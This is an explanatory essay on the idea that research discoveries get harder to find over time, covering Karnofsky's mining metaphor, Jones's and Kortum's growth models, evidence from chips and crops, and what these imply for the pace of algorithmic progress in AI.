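# Innovation as mining: diminishing returns to new algorithmic ideas and the pace of AI progress

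## What it means to say that ideas are mined

Innovation as mining is a hypothesis about why new ideas get harder to find over time. It compares the ideas in a field to ore in the ground. People take what is near the surface first, so those who come later have to dig deeper to find anything as valuable. The hypothesis matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because much of the field's progress comes from better methods, and AI systems have begun to find some of them.

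The name comes from the writer Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Where's Today's Beethoven?* Karnofsky asked why the most admired composers and scientists so often lived long ago, when far more people now have the schooling and health to compete with them. Karnofsky's main answer was mining. When a new field opens, people rush in and the early discoveries take little effort, but output per person then declines without anyone having become worse at the work. Karnofsky also considered two other explanations: some past culture may have had a knack for innovation that later ones lost, or critics may just favour the past. In *Reader reactions and update on "Where's Today's Beethoven"*, Karnofsky admitted to having undersold the second.

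Karnofsky's follow-up essay, *Why it matters if "ideas get harder to find"*, contrasts mining with what Karnofsky takes to be the usual picture, "conjuring ideas from thin air". If innovators conjure ideas, the person who had an idea deserves credit for all the good it does. The website ScienceHeroes.com assigns credit this way, counting every life a technology ever saved. If innovators mine ideas, a scientist only made the idea arrive sooner, and deserves credit for the lives saved before someone else would have found it. Karnofsky accepts the odd consequence that being very far ahead of one's time may count as a miss, because if an idea sat unused for decades, someone else could have had it during those decades at no particular loss to the world. Karnofsky also doubts that a clone of Shakespeare would reach Shakespeare's stature today, and guesses that the clone would at best have a career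 like that of the screenwriter Aaron Sorkin.

### Depletion and replaceability

The Shakespeare guess and the complaint about ScienceHeroes rest on different claims. The guess depends on *depletion*, meaning that ideas in a field get harder to find as people find more of them, so the same talent yields less. The complaint depends on *replaceability*, meaning that somebody else would have found the idea if the discoverer had not, so the discoverer's contribution is the time saved. The mining metaphor makes these look like one claim, but either can be true without the other.

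Art shows how depletion might hold without replaceability. In *How artistic ideas could get harder to find*, Karnofsky argues that audiences enjoy a work less when it too closely resembles one they know, so every admired work removes options for the next artist. Old works also add options, since artists can extend or subvert them, as *West Side Story* did with *Romeo and Juliet*. This is a decent argument for depletion, but it gives no reason to think that another composer would have written something to fill the place of the Fifth Symphony if Beethoven had died young. Karnofsky believes replaceability applies to art too, but that claim needs a separate argument.

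Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus independently, so losing either of them would probably have delayed it only modestly. That would be true even if the next big idea in mathematics had been no harder to find than calculus.

A hypothetical example shows how the claims interact. Suppose ten equally good laboratories are looking for the same method, that together they would find it after a year on average, and that past failures don't shorten a laboratory's remaining search. If one of them finds the method today, its head start is the time the other nine would have needed to find it, which is about thirteen months on average (one year divided by 0.9). If depletion makes the next method twice as hard to find and the same ten laboratories look for it, the average head start grows to about twenty-seven months. Depletion therefore lengthens a discoverer's head start unless the number of searchers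 grows along with the difficulty. Real laboratories learn from failure and are often partway there when a rival succeeds, so real head starts should be shorter than these, and how much they are worth is a separate question.

In AI, rivals often match a new capability quickly, which looks like replaceability but is partly copying. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less computation. Ho finds this less mysterious if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Distillation shows that an idea can spread fast, but not whether the follower would have found it alone, or how much later.

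### Foragers and rock faces

Scott Alexander's *The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* describes depletion using foragers instead of miners. They pitch camp, take all the food nearby, and then have to walk further and further to find more. Wolves eat anyone still out at night, so nobody can forage beyond a day's walk. The walk represents learning what others already know, and the day represents a scientist's lifespan.

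In Alexander's rough numbers, the first forager doesn't have to walk and gathers for twelve hours at 100 points an hour, for a total of 1,200. A later forager walks six hours to half-stripped ground and gathers for the remaining six, for 300 points. Returns fall much faster for amateurs. At first, a weaver who forages for two spare hours a day gathers a sixth as much as a full-time forager. Once the ground around camp is 99% bare and the ground three hours away is half bare, the weaver gathers 2 points a day and the full-time forager 450.

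Early scientists should therefore make more and larger discoveries, make them at younger ages, and more often be amateurs. These trends should be slower among the most brilliant scientists, who are like unusually tall foragers. The first person seven feet tall can pick fruit beside the camp that nobody else could reach. Such people may also be hard to replace, since the wait for the next person of that height may be long. On age, Alexander cites work by Jones and Weinberg, which found that physicists' mean age at their Nobel-winning achievements since 1980 is 48. Academic politics could produce the same pattern, since a young scientist without a laboratory may lose the credit to a mentor. Alexander guesses that the trends are about 75% mechanical and 25% political.

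One reply to Alexander returns to the mining metaphor and changes two things. Humanity starts in a small cave and digs outward, which yields ore but also exposes fresh rock, meaning questions, instruments and techniques that earlier researchers did not have. The walk to the rock face also matters much less, because earlier diggers have left tunnels. Learning a result from a textbook takes far less time than the research that produced it.

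The amount of fresh rock that digging exposes depends on the number of dimensions in which people can dig. Along a line, digging exposes exactly as much rock as it removes, and extra diggers barely help. In higher dimensions, the exposed surface grows with the hole. If the hole keeps its shape, doubling the amount of rock removed increases that surface by 41% in two dimensions, 59% in three and 87% in ten. If the space of ideas has many dimensions, the room for researchers to work without crowding one another grows almost as fast as the stock of past discoveries. Nobody knows how many dimensions the space of ideas has, or whether the question has a definite answer.

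The two pictures differ on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Alexander treats it as an exception to the rule, as if foragers had found an unknown cave full of mushrooms just outside the camp and, for a brief period, did as well as the first foragers. Newton and Einstein could not have made these discoveries because they had no TPUs (Google's chips for AI). In the rock-face picture, machine learning is an ordinary case, because earlier research produced the chips that opened up the field. New fields should also keep appearing in this way.

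The rock-face version also has implications that Alexander's does not. Progress on famous old questions should be slow, because people would have cleared the soft rock near the entrance long ago, but total progress need not slow. Choosing where to dig should become a scarcer skill than digging. Only the foraging version centers on a lengthening apprenticeship, which affects the age at which people innovate and what amateurs can contribute. In Karnofsky's version, output should track the number of people with a real chance to innovate, and increasing that number should matter more than reforming culture or institutions.

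Impressions are a poor guide to which picture is right. *To what extent have ideas and scientific discoveries gotten harder to find?* points out that past discoveries are public knowledge, while only experts at the edge of a field can see what remains to be found, so a field may look more depleted than it is. Economists also have models, similar to the rock-face picture, in which new ideas come from combining old ones. These models imply that innovation accelerates, which *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* finds fits the very long run of technological history but does not seem to fit the present. Bloom and co-authors, in the work behind the phrase "ideas are getting harder to find", likewise report that the number of researchers has grown enormously while measures of progress have not. If fresh rock is appearing, there has not been enough of it to offset depletion in those measures.

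Which picture is right affects how much AI systems could lower the cost of research. If research is expensive because of the long walk to the frontier, AI could cut the cost sharply, since a developer can train one system and run many copies that all start there. If it is expensive because of the digging for new ideas, copies help only to the extent that they can dig.

### Algorithms, compute and data

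An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows. AI researchers use the word more broadly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) includes under the term a model's architecture (how its parts connect), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model during training), and the decision of how to divide a budget between a larger model and more data.

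A hospital where every doctor examined every patient would be thorough but very slow. If a receptionist sends each patient to two suitable specialists, the hospital can employ many more doctors without making each visit longer. Mixture-of-experts applies this idea to language models, programs that learn from text to predict what comes next. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, on every token (a word or piece of a word). A mixture-of-experts model has a small routing component that picks a few sub-networks to use for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, an example in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token.

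The gain is real, but its size is hard to determine. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a small mixture-of-experts model that can outperform dense models trained with six to seven times more compute, while Gundlach and colleagues count the idea as a factor of two in their own tally. A drawback is that all the idle sub-networks still take up memory.

*Compute* here means the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment with models. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and performance tends to rise along a fairly regular curve. A better algorithm shifts the curve, so the developer reaches the same performance with less compute. Better data can do this too, since a model may learn a skill sooner from well-chosen examples than from raw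 web pages. For this reason Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts better data and better algorithms together as software progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data has brought far larger gains than most recent algorithmic improvements.

*Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method halves the compute needed, algorithmic efficiency doubles. In the simplest account, gains in efficiency multiply with gains in compute. A developer who uses ten times the compute with a method three times as efficient gets a model that would have taken thirty times the compute with the old method.

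By this measure, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the same years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) similarly found, from 809 models, that compute accounts for 80–90% of the differences in performance at the frontier, though better methods matter much more below it. This limits how much the depletion of ideas can slow AI progress, because a laboratory that has run out of ideas can still buy more chips, as long as it can pay for them.

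### Effort against difficulty

*Research effort* is everything that goes into the search for ideas: researchers' work, the labour of AI systems, and experiments. Economists often measure it by counting researchers, but that works badly once part of the workforce is software. One alternative is to measure it in money. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. On the margin, each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Experiments count as research effort because a promising idea may not work. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Finding out which ones work therefore takes a lot of compute.

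Whether progress slows depends on how fast effort grows as well as on depletion. If each year's improvement takes 20% more effort than the last, a field whose effort grows by 20% a year keeps a steady pace. Progress slows if effort grows more slowly than that and speeds up if it grows faster. For most of history the extra effort came from more people, and Karnofsky expects stagnation eventually unless population growth, or something with a similar effect such as advanced AI, keeps increasing the effort.

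AI labour can grow much faster than a human population. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and more efficient models get more work out of every chip. The public record of what this labour has found so far is uneven. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp rise in the discovery of software vulnerabilities and a probable one in mathematics, but no clear acceleration across seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, though AI companies may be keeping their best finds secret. The pace of AI's own progress then depends on whether research effort, which now includes AI labour, grows faster than the search gets harder.

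## A formula for ideas that get harder to find

Economists have a standard formula for the contest between growing effort and a harder search. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) revised an earlier theory by Paul Romer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI like this:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

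A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that converts effort into progress. The two exponents are the most interesting part of the formula.

The first, λ, describes how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a given month. If λ = 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many, because they keep finding the same things. Economists call this "stepping on toes". When λ is below 1, adding researchers to go faster also means less progress per researcher. With λ = 0.5 and ignoring depletion, ten times the usual staff makes only about 3.2 years' worth of normal progress in a year, while the usual staff would make ten years' worth in ten years.

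The second exponent, β, measures *depletion*. Dividing both sides of the formula by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^−β. Each time the technology doubles, the growth rate from the same effort falls by a factor of 2^β. If β = 1, the growth rate halves.

This is a weaker claim than "past discoveries get in the way". When β is between 0 and 1, a month's work still improves an advanced technology more than a primitive one in absolute terms, but less in proportion. Past success reduces the absolute gain only when β is above 1. In the mining metaphor, β is the net effect of the ore already removed and the fresh rock and better tools that came with removing it.

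Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that Romer's 1990 model amounts to the same formula with λ = 1 and β = 0. A research staff of fixed size then raises technology by the same percentage every year, and doubling the staff doubles that percentage. But research staffs have grown a great deal. If the population grows exponentially and a fixed share of people do research, Romer's version implies that technology's growth rate also grows exponentially. Nothing like that happened in the twentieth century, so Jones let β be greater than zero.

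Other economists reconciled steady growth with a growing research staff without assuming depletion. They kept β at zero and supposed that a larger population makes a wider range of products, so that the number of researchers per product stays the same. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly as fast as the population. Growth accelerates again if products multiply more slowly than people, and if they multiply faster, long-run growth depends on population growth, as it does in Jones's own model.

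### Adding up the effort

The formula gives the speed of progress at a single moment. To find the total progress over several years, divide both sides by A^(1−β), which leaves A^(β−1) dA/dt = δ R^λ. The left side is the rate at which A^β/β changes. Adding up both sides over time therefore gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ R^λ dt

where A₀ is the starting level and the integral is all the research done since then, after the loss to duplication. A^β rises by the same amount for every unit of this research, however advanced the technology already is. A itself usually does not.

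If a field had put in twice the effort at every date, the integral would be 2^λ times as large. Once the starting level is small by comparison, A would be 2^(λ/β) times as high. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. More duplication or more depletion lowers it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses r as its main measure of the returns to research.

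The value of r depends on how people measure A. As Tadepalli points out, technology has no natural units. If one economist measures a technology by some index and another uses the square of that index, the second will find half the β and twice the r for the same research. Comparing r across fields makes no sense without checking what A stands for in each.

In AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, and r then measures the returns to software research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the simple example of the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

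If λ = 1 and everything done before 2019 counts as part of the starting total, such a gain would have required the total stock of research to grow about 26-fold for r = 2, 700-fold for r = 1, and 3,600-fold for r = 0.8. Because small differences in r matter a lot over a gain this large, researchers have put much work into estimating it.

### Constant effort and growing effort

If λ = 1 and research effort is constant, A^β rises by the same amount every year. Each doubling of A multiplies A^β by 2^β, so the next doubling needs an increase in A^β that is 2^β times as large and takes 2^β times as long.

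If effort instead grows at a constant rate g, the growth rate of technology tends towards (λ/β)g, or r times g. Technology's growth rate, δ R^λ A^−β, is steady only when R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which happens at this pace. If technology grows faster than that, A^β rises faster than R^λ and growth slows, while if it grows more slowly, growth picks up.

The table shows both cases for three values of r, with λ = 1 throughout. The figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any field.

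| r | β | Constant effort: length of each doubling relative to the last | Constant effort: time for five doublings if the first takes a year | Effort doubling every two years: time per doubling of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | about 1.4 times | about 11 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 31 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | about 2.4 times | about 54 years | 2.5 years |

Under constant effort, growth slows in every row, including the one where r = 2, but it never stops, because the formula has no ceiling. When r = 1, technology improves by the same amount each year. This value is an important threshold only if AI supplies the research effort, because each gain in efficiency then also adds to the research workforce.

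The last column shows that steady exponential progress is compatible with even very strong depletion. If β = 4, each doubling of the technology makes the same effort sixteen times less productive. Yet if effort doubles every year, the technology still doubles every four years, indefinitely. An observer could not tell from the progress curve alone how much harder the search had become.

Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the effort behind it, is also a poor measure of how severe depletion is. On a steady path, the growth rate is constant while effort rises, so research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort grows, whether β is 0.5 or 4. Measuring the severity of depletion requires comparing the growth rate of the technology with the growth rate of effort. Dividing the first by the second gives r directly, though Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and warn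 that it can mislead when λ is small.

Progress can also slow quickly when it follows a smooth curve. In the middle row of the table, effort and technology both double every two years. If effort suddenly stopped growing, with no loss of researchers or skill, the next doubling of technology would take about 2.9 years, the one after that 5.8, and the third 11.5. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, raises a similar concern about the United States, where growth has run above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because education levels and the intensity of research kept rising. Neither can rise forever.

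In Jones's model, a single, permanent increase in research effort raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate. Suppose a field's research staff doubles every two years, and a government then pays to keep it at twice the size it would otherwise have been. The field will always have the staff it would otherwise have had two years later, and in the long run it will also have the technology it would otherwise have had two years later, whatever the values of λ and β. This is the mining hypothesis applied to a whole field, since the extra researchers only bring discoveries forward by two years.

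### Why the search would get harder

The formula assumes that ideas get harder to find but doesn't explain why. The economist Samuel Kortum offered one explanation in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), which treated research as a series of random draws. He wanted to know why research employment in the United States had risen six-fold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant.

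*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994) contains an early version of the model. Each new idea is a technique whose quality is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and an inventor can patent it only if it beats the best technique so far. After N draws, the best one is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the latest draw sets a record is 1 in N, whatever the distribution. On average there are about 5 records in the first 100 draws, 7.5 in the first 1,000 and 14 in the first million. Researchers remain as good as ever, but the technique they have to beat keeps improving. To keep records coming at a constant rate, the total number of draws has to grow exponentially.

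How much progress each record brings does depend on the distribution's upper tail, which determines how common very good ideas are. Suppose every idea has a score. In a thin-tailed example, the chance of scoring above x falls tenfold for every extra point. In a fat-tailed example, that chance is 1/x², so an idea ten times better is a hundred times rarer. The record after N draws is roughly the score that one draw in N exceeds.

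| Draws | Record under the thin tail | Record under the fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 1,000 |

With the thin tail, each hundredfold increase in draws adds two points to the record. The first such increase in the table doubles the record and the second raises it by only half, so percentage growth falls toward zero even if the number of draws grows exponentially. With the fat tail, each hundredfold increase multiplies the record by ten, so the record grows exponentially if the number of draws does.

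The fat-tailed case is Jones's formula in another form. The record grows with the square root of the number of draws, so its square grows in proportion to the draws. If each unit of effort produces one draw, this matches the integral above with λ = 1 and β = 2. More generally, if the chance of beating x falls as 1/x^β, that exponent is the β in Jones's formula. Depletion then reflects how rare excellent ideas are, and a thinner tail means faster depletion.

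Distributions with fat tails of this kind are called Pareto distributions. Kortum needed one because only a Pareto distribution keeps the average percentage improvement the same however high the record already is. Romer's assumption that constant effort gives constant growth would need a far fatter tail. The chance of an idea beating x would have to fall only as 1 over the logarithm of x, so about 7% of all ideas would score above a million. Jones (2022) derives this tail in *Recipes and Economic Growth* but does not consider it a realistic model of growth.

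Jones was also uneasy about having to assume a Pareto tail. The assumption may be true, but economists usually try to explain Pareto distributions rather than assume them. Kortum's draws also leave out that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. Jones found that accounting for these combinations can remove the need to assume a Pareto tail.

An idea is like a recipe. With N ingredients that can each be included or left out, there are 2^N possible recipes, so every new ingredient doubles the number. Most of them are worthless. Jones reports that when Romer presented calculations like these at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". If good recipes are rare, with the thin tail from the example, the best of the roughly 10^30 recipes from 100 ingredients scores about 30. Doubling the ingredients to 200 gives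 roughly 10^60 recipes and a best score of about 60. The best score grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, so if that number grows exponentially, the best score does too, even without a fat tail.

In Jones's model, the exploding number of combinations only just makes up for the scarcity of good recipes, so it doesn't rule out depletion. Researchers still have to bring in the ingredients, and they do so under the same law of motion as before, with N in place of A. Long-run growth is again proportional to growth in the number of researchers.

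The model depends most on the assumption that researchers who add an ingredient learn the value of every recipe it makes possible. After the first hundred ingredients, the next one adds another 10^30 recipes, too many to test one at a time. The model is therefore plausible only if researchers can rule out bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, without trying them.

The result also depends on how thin the tail is. With a somewhat fatter tail, such as that of the lognormal distribution, growth speeds up without limit. With a much thinner one, the record rises only linearly. So knowing that ideas combine isn't enough to predict how fast progress should be.

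The two models differ on how the flow of new ideas must change over time to sustain exponential growth. In Kortum's, a constant flow of valuable ideas is enough, because each brings a percentage improvement, while in Jones's, where ideas are small, the flow has to rise exponentially. Jones points out that patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, which favours his combinatorial model. Kortum found a flat trend in patenting, but he counted only domestic inventions and acknowledged that a count of all patents granted in the United States would show an upward trend. Patents are also an unreliable measure, since changes in the law can alter how many people file. The evidence favours Jones's model, but not strongly enough to rule out Kortum's for any particular field.

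### What one number leaves out

All of these models describe a field's knowledge with a single number, A. For AI this is a simplification, because a new method may save more compute in large AI models than in small ones, and progress on a narrow test may not carry over to a broad one. The value of A can therefore depend on the model size and the test used to measure it.

Measuring effort with a single number also implies that enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the single number with a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do.

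A more basic problem is that A doesn't reflect whether past finds were shallow or deep. Suppose two laboratories have each doubled the efficiency of the same model. One made forty small changes to settings and code, and has now tried most changes of that kind. The other replaced one central component and hasn't yet retuned anything around it. Both have the same A, so the formula predicts the same progress for the same effort. In practice, the second laboratory will probably find further gains easier to make for some months.

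Kortum's random draws are a special case in which the record to beat is all that matters about the past, because each draw is independent of the ones before it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, argue that real research is more like moving through a landscape, where you can't infer what is nearby from the height you have reached. A single number leaves out what is nearby, and this matters most when some searchers can reach only the easier ideas, which is how Cunningham and Shetty describe today's AI agents.

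## Evidence from fields outside AI, and the case against depletion

The best-known evidence for depletion comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They measured research productivity for various technologies by dividing each technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. Romer assumed in his model that research productivity stays constant, but they found it falling in every case they examined.

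"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort from spending rather than headcount. It divides spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, or about 35% growth a year. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, yields grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease, with progress measured by the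 fall in deaths.

For the US economy as a whole, the working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) reports that research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity (economic growth per unit of research effort) has fallen 41-fold. Slower economic growth accounts for less than a factor of two of that fall. The rest comes from the increase in research effort, which did not make the economy grow faster.

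The case studies and the economy-wide figures each help answer an objection to the other. Research productivity could fall within every existing field without falling across the economy if people kept opening new fields, as they did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors. But the economy-wide figures also show a decline. Jones's rivals could explain that decline by supposing that a growing research staff spreads out over more products, but research productivity would then stay constant within each field, and the case studies show it falling.

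### How much harder?

Falling research productivity means only that constant effort no longer brings constant percentage growth. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* on the paper by Bloom and colleagues asked why that should be the benchmark. They concede part of the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They chose the benchmark because most recent models of economic growth assume it.

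A stricter test is whether a researcher now adds less in absolute terms. The last two rows of this table are calculations from the figures above, assuming that effort and technology both grew steadily.

| | Chips, 1971–2014 | Crops, 1969–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in transistor density or yield | 35% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Growth in research effort | 18-fold | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| Doublings of the technology per doubling of effort (r) | about 5 | about 0.2 to 0.3 |
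| Absolute gain per unit of effort at the end, compared with the start | more than 100,000 times as large | between a third and a thirteenth as large |

Crop research shows depletion whether each researcher's contribution is measured as a percentage gain or an absolute one. Chip research shows it only in percentage terms, since a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971. Yet research productivity fell faster in chips than in crops, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that this is because chip research grew so quickly.

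The comparison between the two columns is loose, because doubling transistor density isn't worth the same as doubling wheat yields. Measuring chips by transistor width instead of density would halve r, to about 2.6, which still leaves a large gap between the two fields. The complaint about the benchmark therefore doesn't refute depletion, but it shows that "ideas are getting harder to find" can describe very different degrees of depletion. AI research could fall anywhere in this range.

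### Patents, sales and rivals

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that researchers are as good as ever at producing ideas, but markets have become worse at using them. If farmers don't buy better seeds, for example, yields will stagnate however good the research is.

The essay relies on *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2025), which linked patents to census records of US firms. The average firm now gets 50% more patents per dollar of R&D than in 1977, although the ratio varies so much that the increase may not be real. Breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, a test that identifies the telephone and frozen foods. The essay also cites Decker and co-authors, who found that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but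 that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

The argument about markets concerns only the link between ideas and economic growth. It may explain part of the slowdown in the whole economy. But transistor density is a property of the chip, and weak competition between firms is a poor explanation for why each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers as it once did. The argument applies just as poorly to algorithmic efficiency in AI, which researchers can measure without waiting for anyone to buy the product.

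The patent counts bear on depletion itself, but the two papers measure ideas differently. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as whatever raises a technology by a fixed percentage, while Fort and colleagues count patents. Suppose a field has 18 times as many researchers as it once had and files 18 times as many patents, but its technology improves at the same rate as before. Patents per researcher haven't changed, but each patent now brings an eighteenth of the percentage improvement it once did. Jones's model of ideas as recipes, in which individual ideas are small, implies this pattern. So both papers can be right about their own measure.

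In a newer version of their paper, Fort and colleagues also find a fairly steady relationship between firms' growth in patenting and their growth in labour productivity. The think tank EIG, in its summary, calls this a mystery, since firms seem to be as good as ever at getting ideas from research and growth from ideas. The result narrows the Asterisk argument, because if individual firms turn ideas into growth as well as before, the failure has to lie in competition between firms, with the better ones not expanding as they should.

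Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) challenge depletion more directly in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. Using census data on US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they report that the return on an extra dollar of research has risen sharply, and conclude that research has become more effective at finding ideas that raise productivity. Overall productivity has stagnated all the same, they argue, because firms' ideas now make their rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so each innovation has a shorter life and adds less to growth.

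That explanation also weakens the case against depletion. If a firm makes its product 2% better than a rival's and takes half the rival's customers, its return is large, but the technology has improved by only 2%. If firms overtake each other more often, the return to each winner can rise while the field advances no faster for the same effort. So although the finding is good evidence that research still pays the firms that do it, it is weaker evidence that a field's next improvement is as easy to find as its last.

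### Institutions and the burden of knowledge

Other critics accept that research has become less productive but dispute the reason. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that people should look for other explanations before concluding anything about the nature of ideas. Two popular alternatives are the institutions that fund and organise research, and the "burden of knowledge", the growing amount that people have to learn before they can contribute.

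The burden of knowledge is a cause of depletion rather than an alternative explanation. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams than they used to. This corresponds to the foragers' lengthening walk to food in Alexander's story. Depletion requires only that past discoveries make the next one harder, and here they do so by adding to what inventors must learn first. The remedy, though, would be faster learning rather than better places to search.

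Worsening institutions are a real alternative to depletion, and if they are the cause, reform could restore the old productivity. The previous section's formula gives a rough test: without depletion, a technology's growth rate is δ R^λ, and worse institutions would lower δ. Chip density kept growing at the same rate while R rose 18-fold. Duplication alone could explain this only if λ were zero, meaning the extra researchers contributed nothing. If there were no duplication, worsening institutions would have to have reduced δ 18-fold in chips and 6- to 24-fold in crops, in each case by just enough to cancel the added effort. Depletion explains the steady growth without this coincidence, because growth under depletion settles at a steady multiple of the growth in effort.

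A mixture of depletion and worsening institutions is harder to rule out. With λ = 0.5, chip research institutions would only need to have become about four times worse. Some of the measured decline could well come from poor organisation, and we can't tell how much from the data on effort and growth.

### The fast Fourier transform

Data on whole industries also can't show how much is left to find. In a few areas of mathematics, however, people can prove how much is left, and one of those areas had seemed exhausted for decades.

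The discrete Fourier transform computes the strength of each frequency in a signal, such as a sound recording, from n samples of it. Every output depends on every sample, so the direct method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, splits the samples into two halves, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It transforms each half the same way, halving log₂ n times in all, so the total is about n log₂ n operations. For n = 2^30, roughly a billion samples, the FFT needs about 36 million times fewer operations than the direct method.

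Progress after that was slow. Alman and Rao (2022), in *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms From Matrix Non-Rigidity*, list the records for the constant in front of n log n, which fell from 5 in 1965 to 4 in 1968, about 3.78 in 2004 and 3.769 in 2017. Their own algorithm reached 3.75, so nearly sixty years of work had reduced the number of operations by a quarter. Many researchers conjectured that only constant-factor improvements on n log n were possible, and Alman and Rao mention the scarcity of improvements as one piece of evidence for this.

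Some proofs also showed that n log n was necessary, but only for restricted kinds of algorithm. One from 1973, for example, assumed that the algorithm never multiplies by a number larger than 1. Alman and Rao's algorithm broke these restrictions, and the two suggested that studying ways around such barriers might lead to further gains.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that computes the Fourier transform in about n(log n)^(1−ε) operations. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) gives ε as 10^−13. For a billion samples, that saves less than one operation in a trillion, even with no extra overhead. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects no direct practical use for the algorithm but notes that it broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

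The same release contained a similar result for multiplying large integers. Harvey (2026), who co-discovered the previous best method, says in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that, unlike this one, most of the other surprising results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". Harvey also explains that the size of ε hardly matters to a theorist because, for large enough numbers, any fixed saving in the exponent exceeds everything the field had gained since 1971. Harvey calls who got there first "an irrelevant detail", because such results were bound to appear soon once a system could do this kind of research.

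The search took little computing, given that the problems had resisted people for decades. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result in the release at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced 372 results from about 4,000 open problems. If failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the total was about 32 hours per result.

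A field can thus look exhausted to one kind of searcher but not to another. The AI model resembles Alexander's seven-foot forager, but its reach has limits too, since it failed on about nine problems in ten. People may also have been capable of some of these discoveries all along. Few people spend years on an algorithm they believe is impossible, so slow progress on the FFT may partly reflect how little effort went into beating n log n. Without a measure of that effort, a lack of discoveries is poor evidence that none remain.

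### A seam that ran out, and a floor

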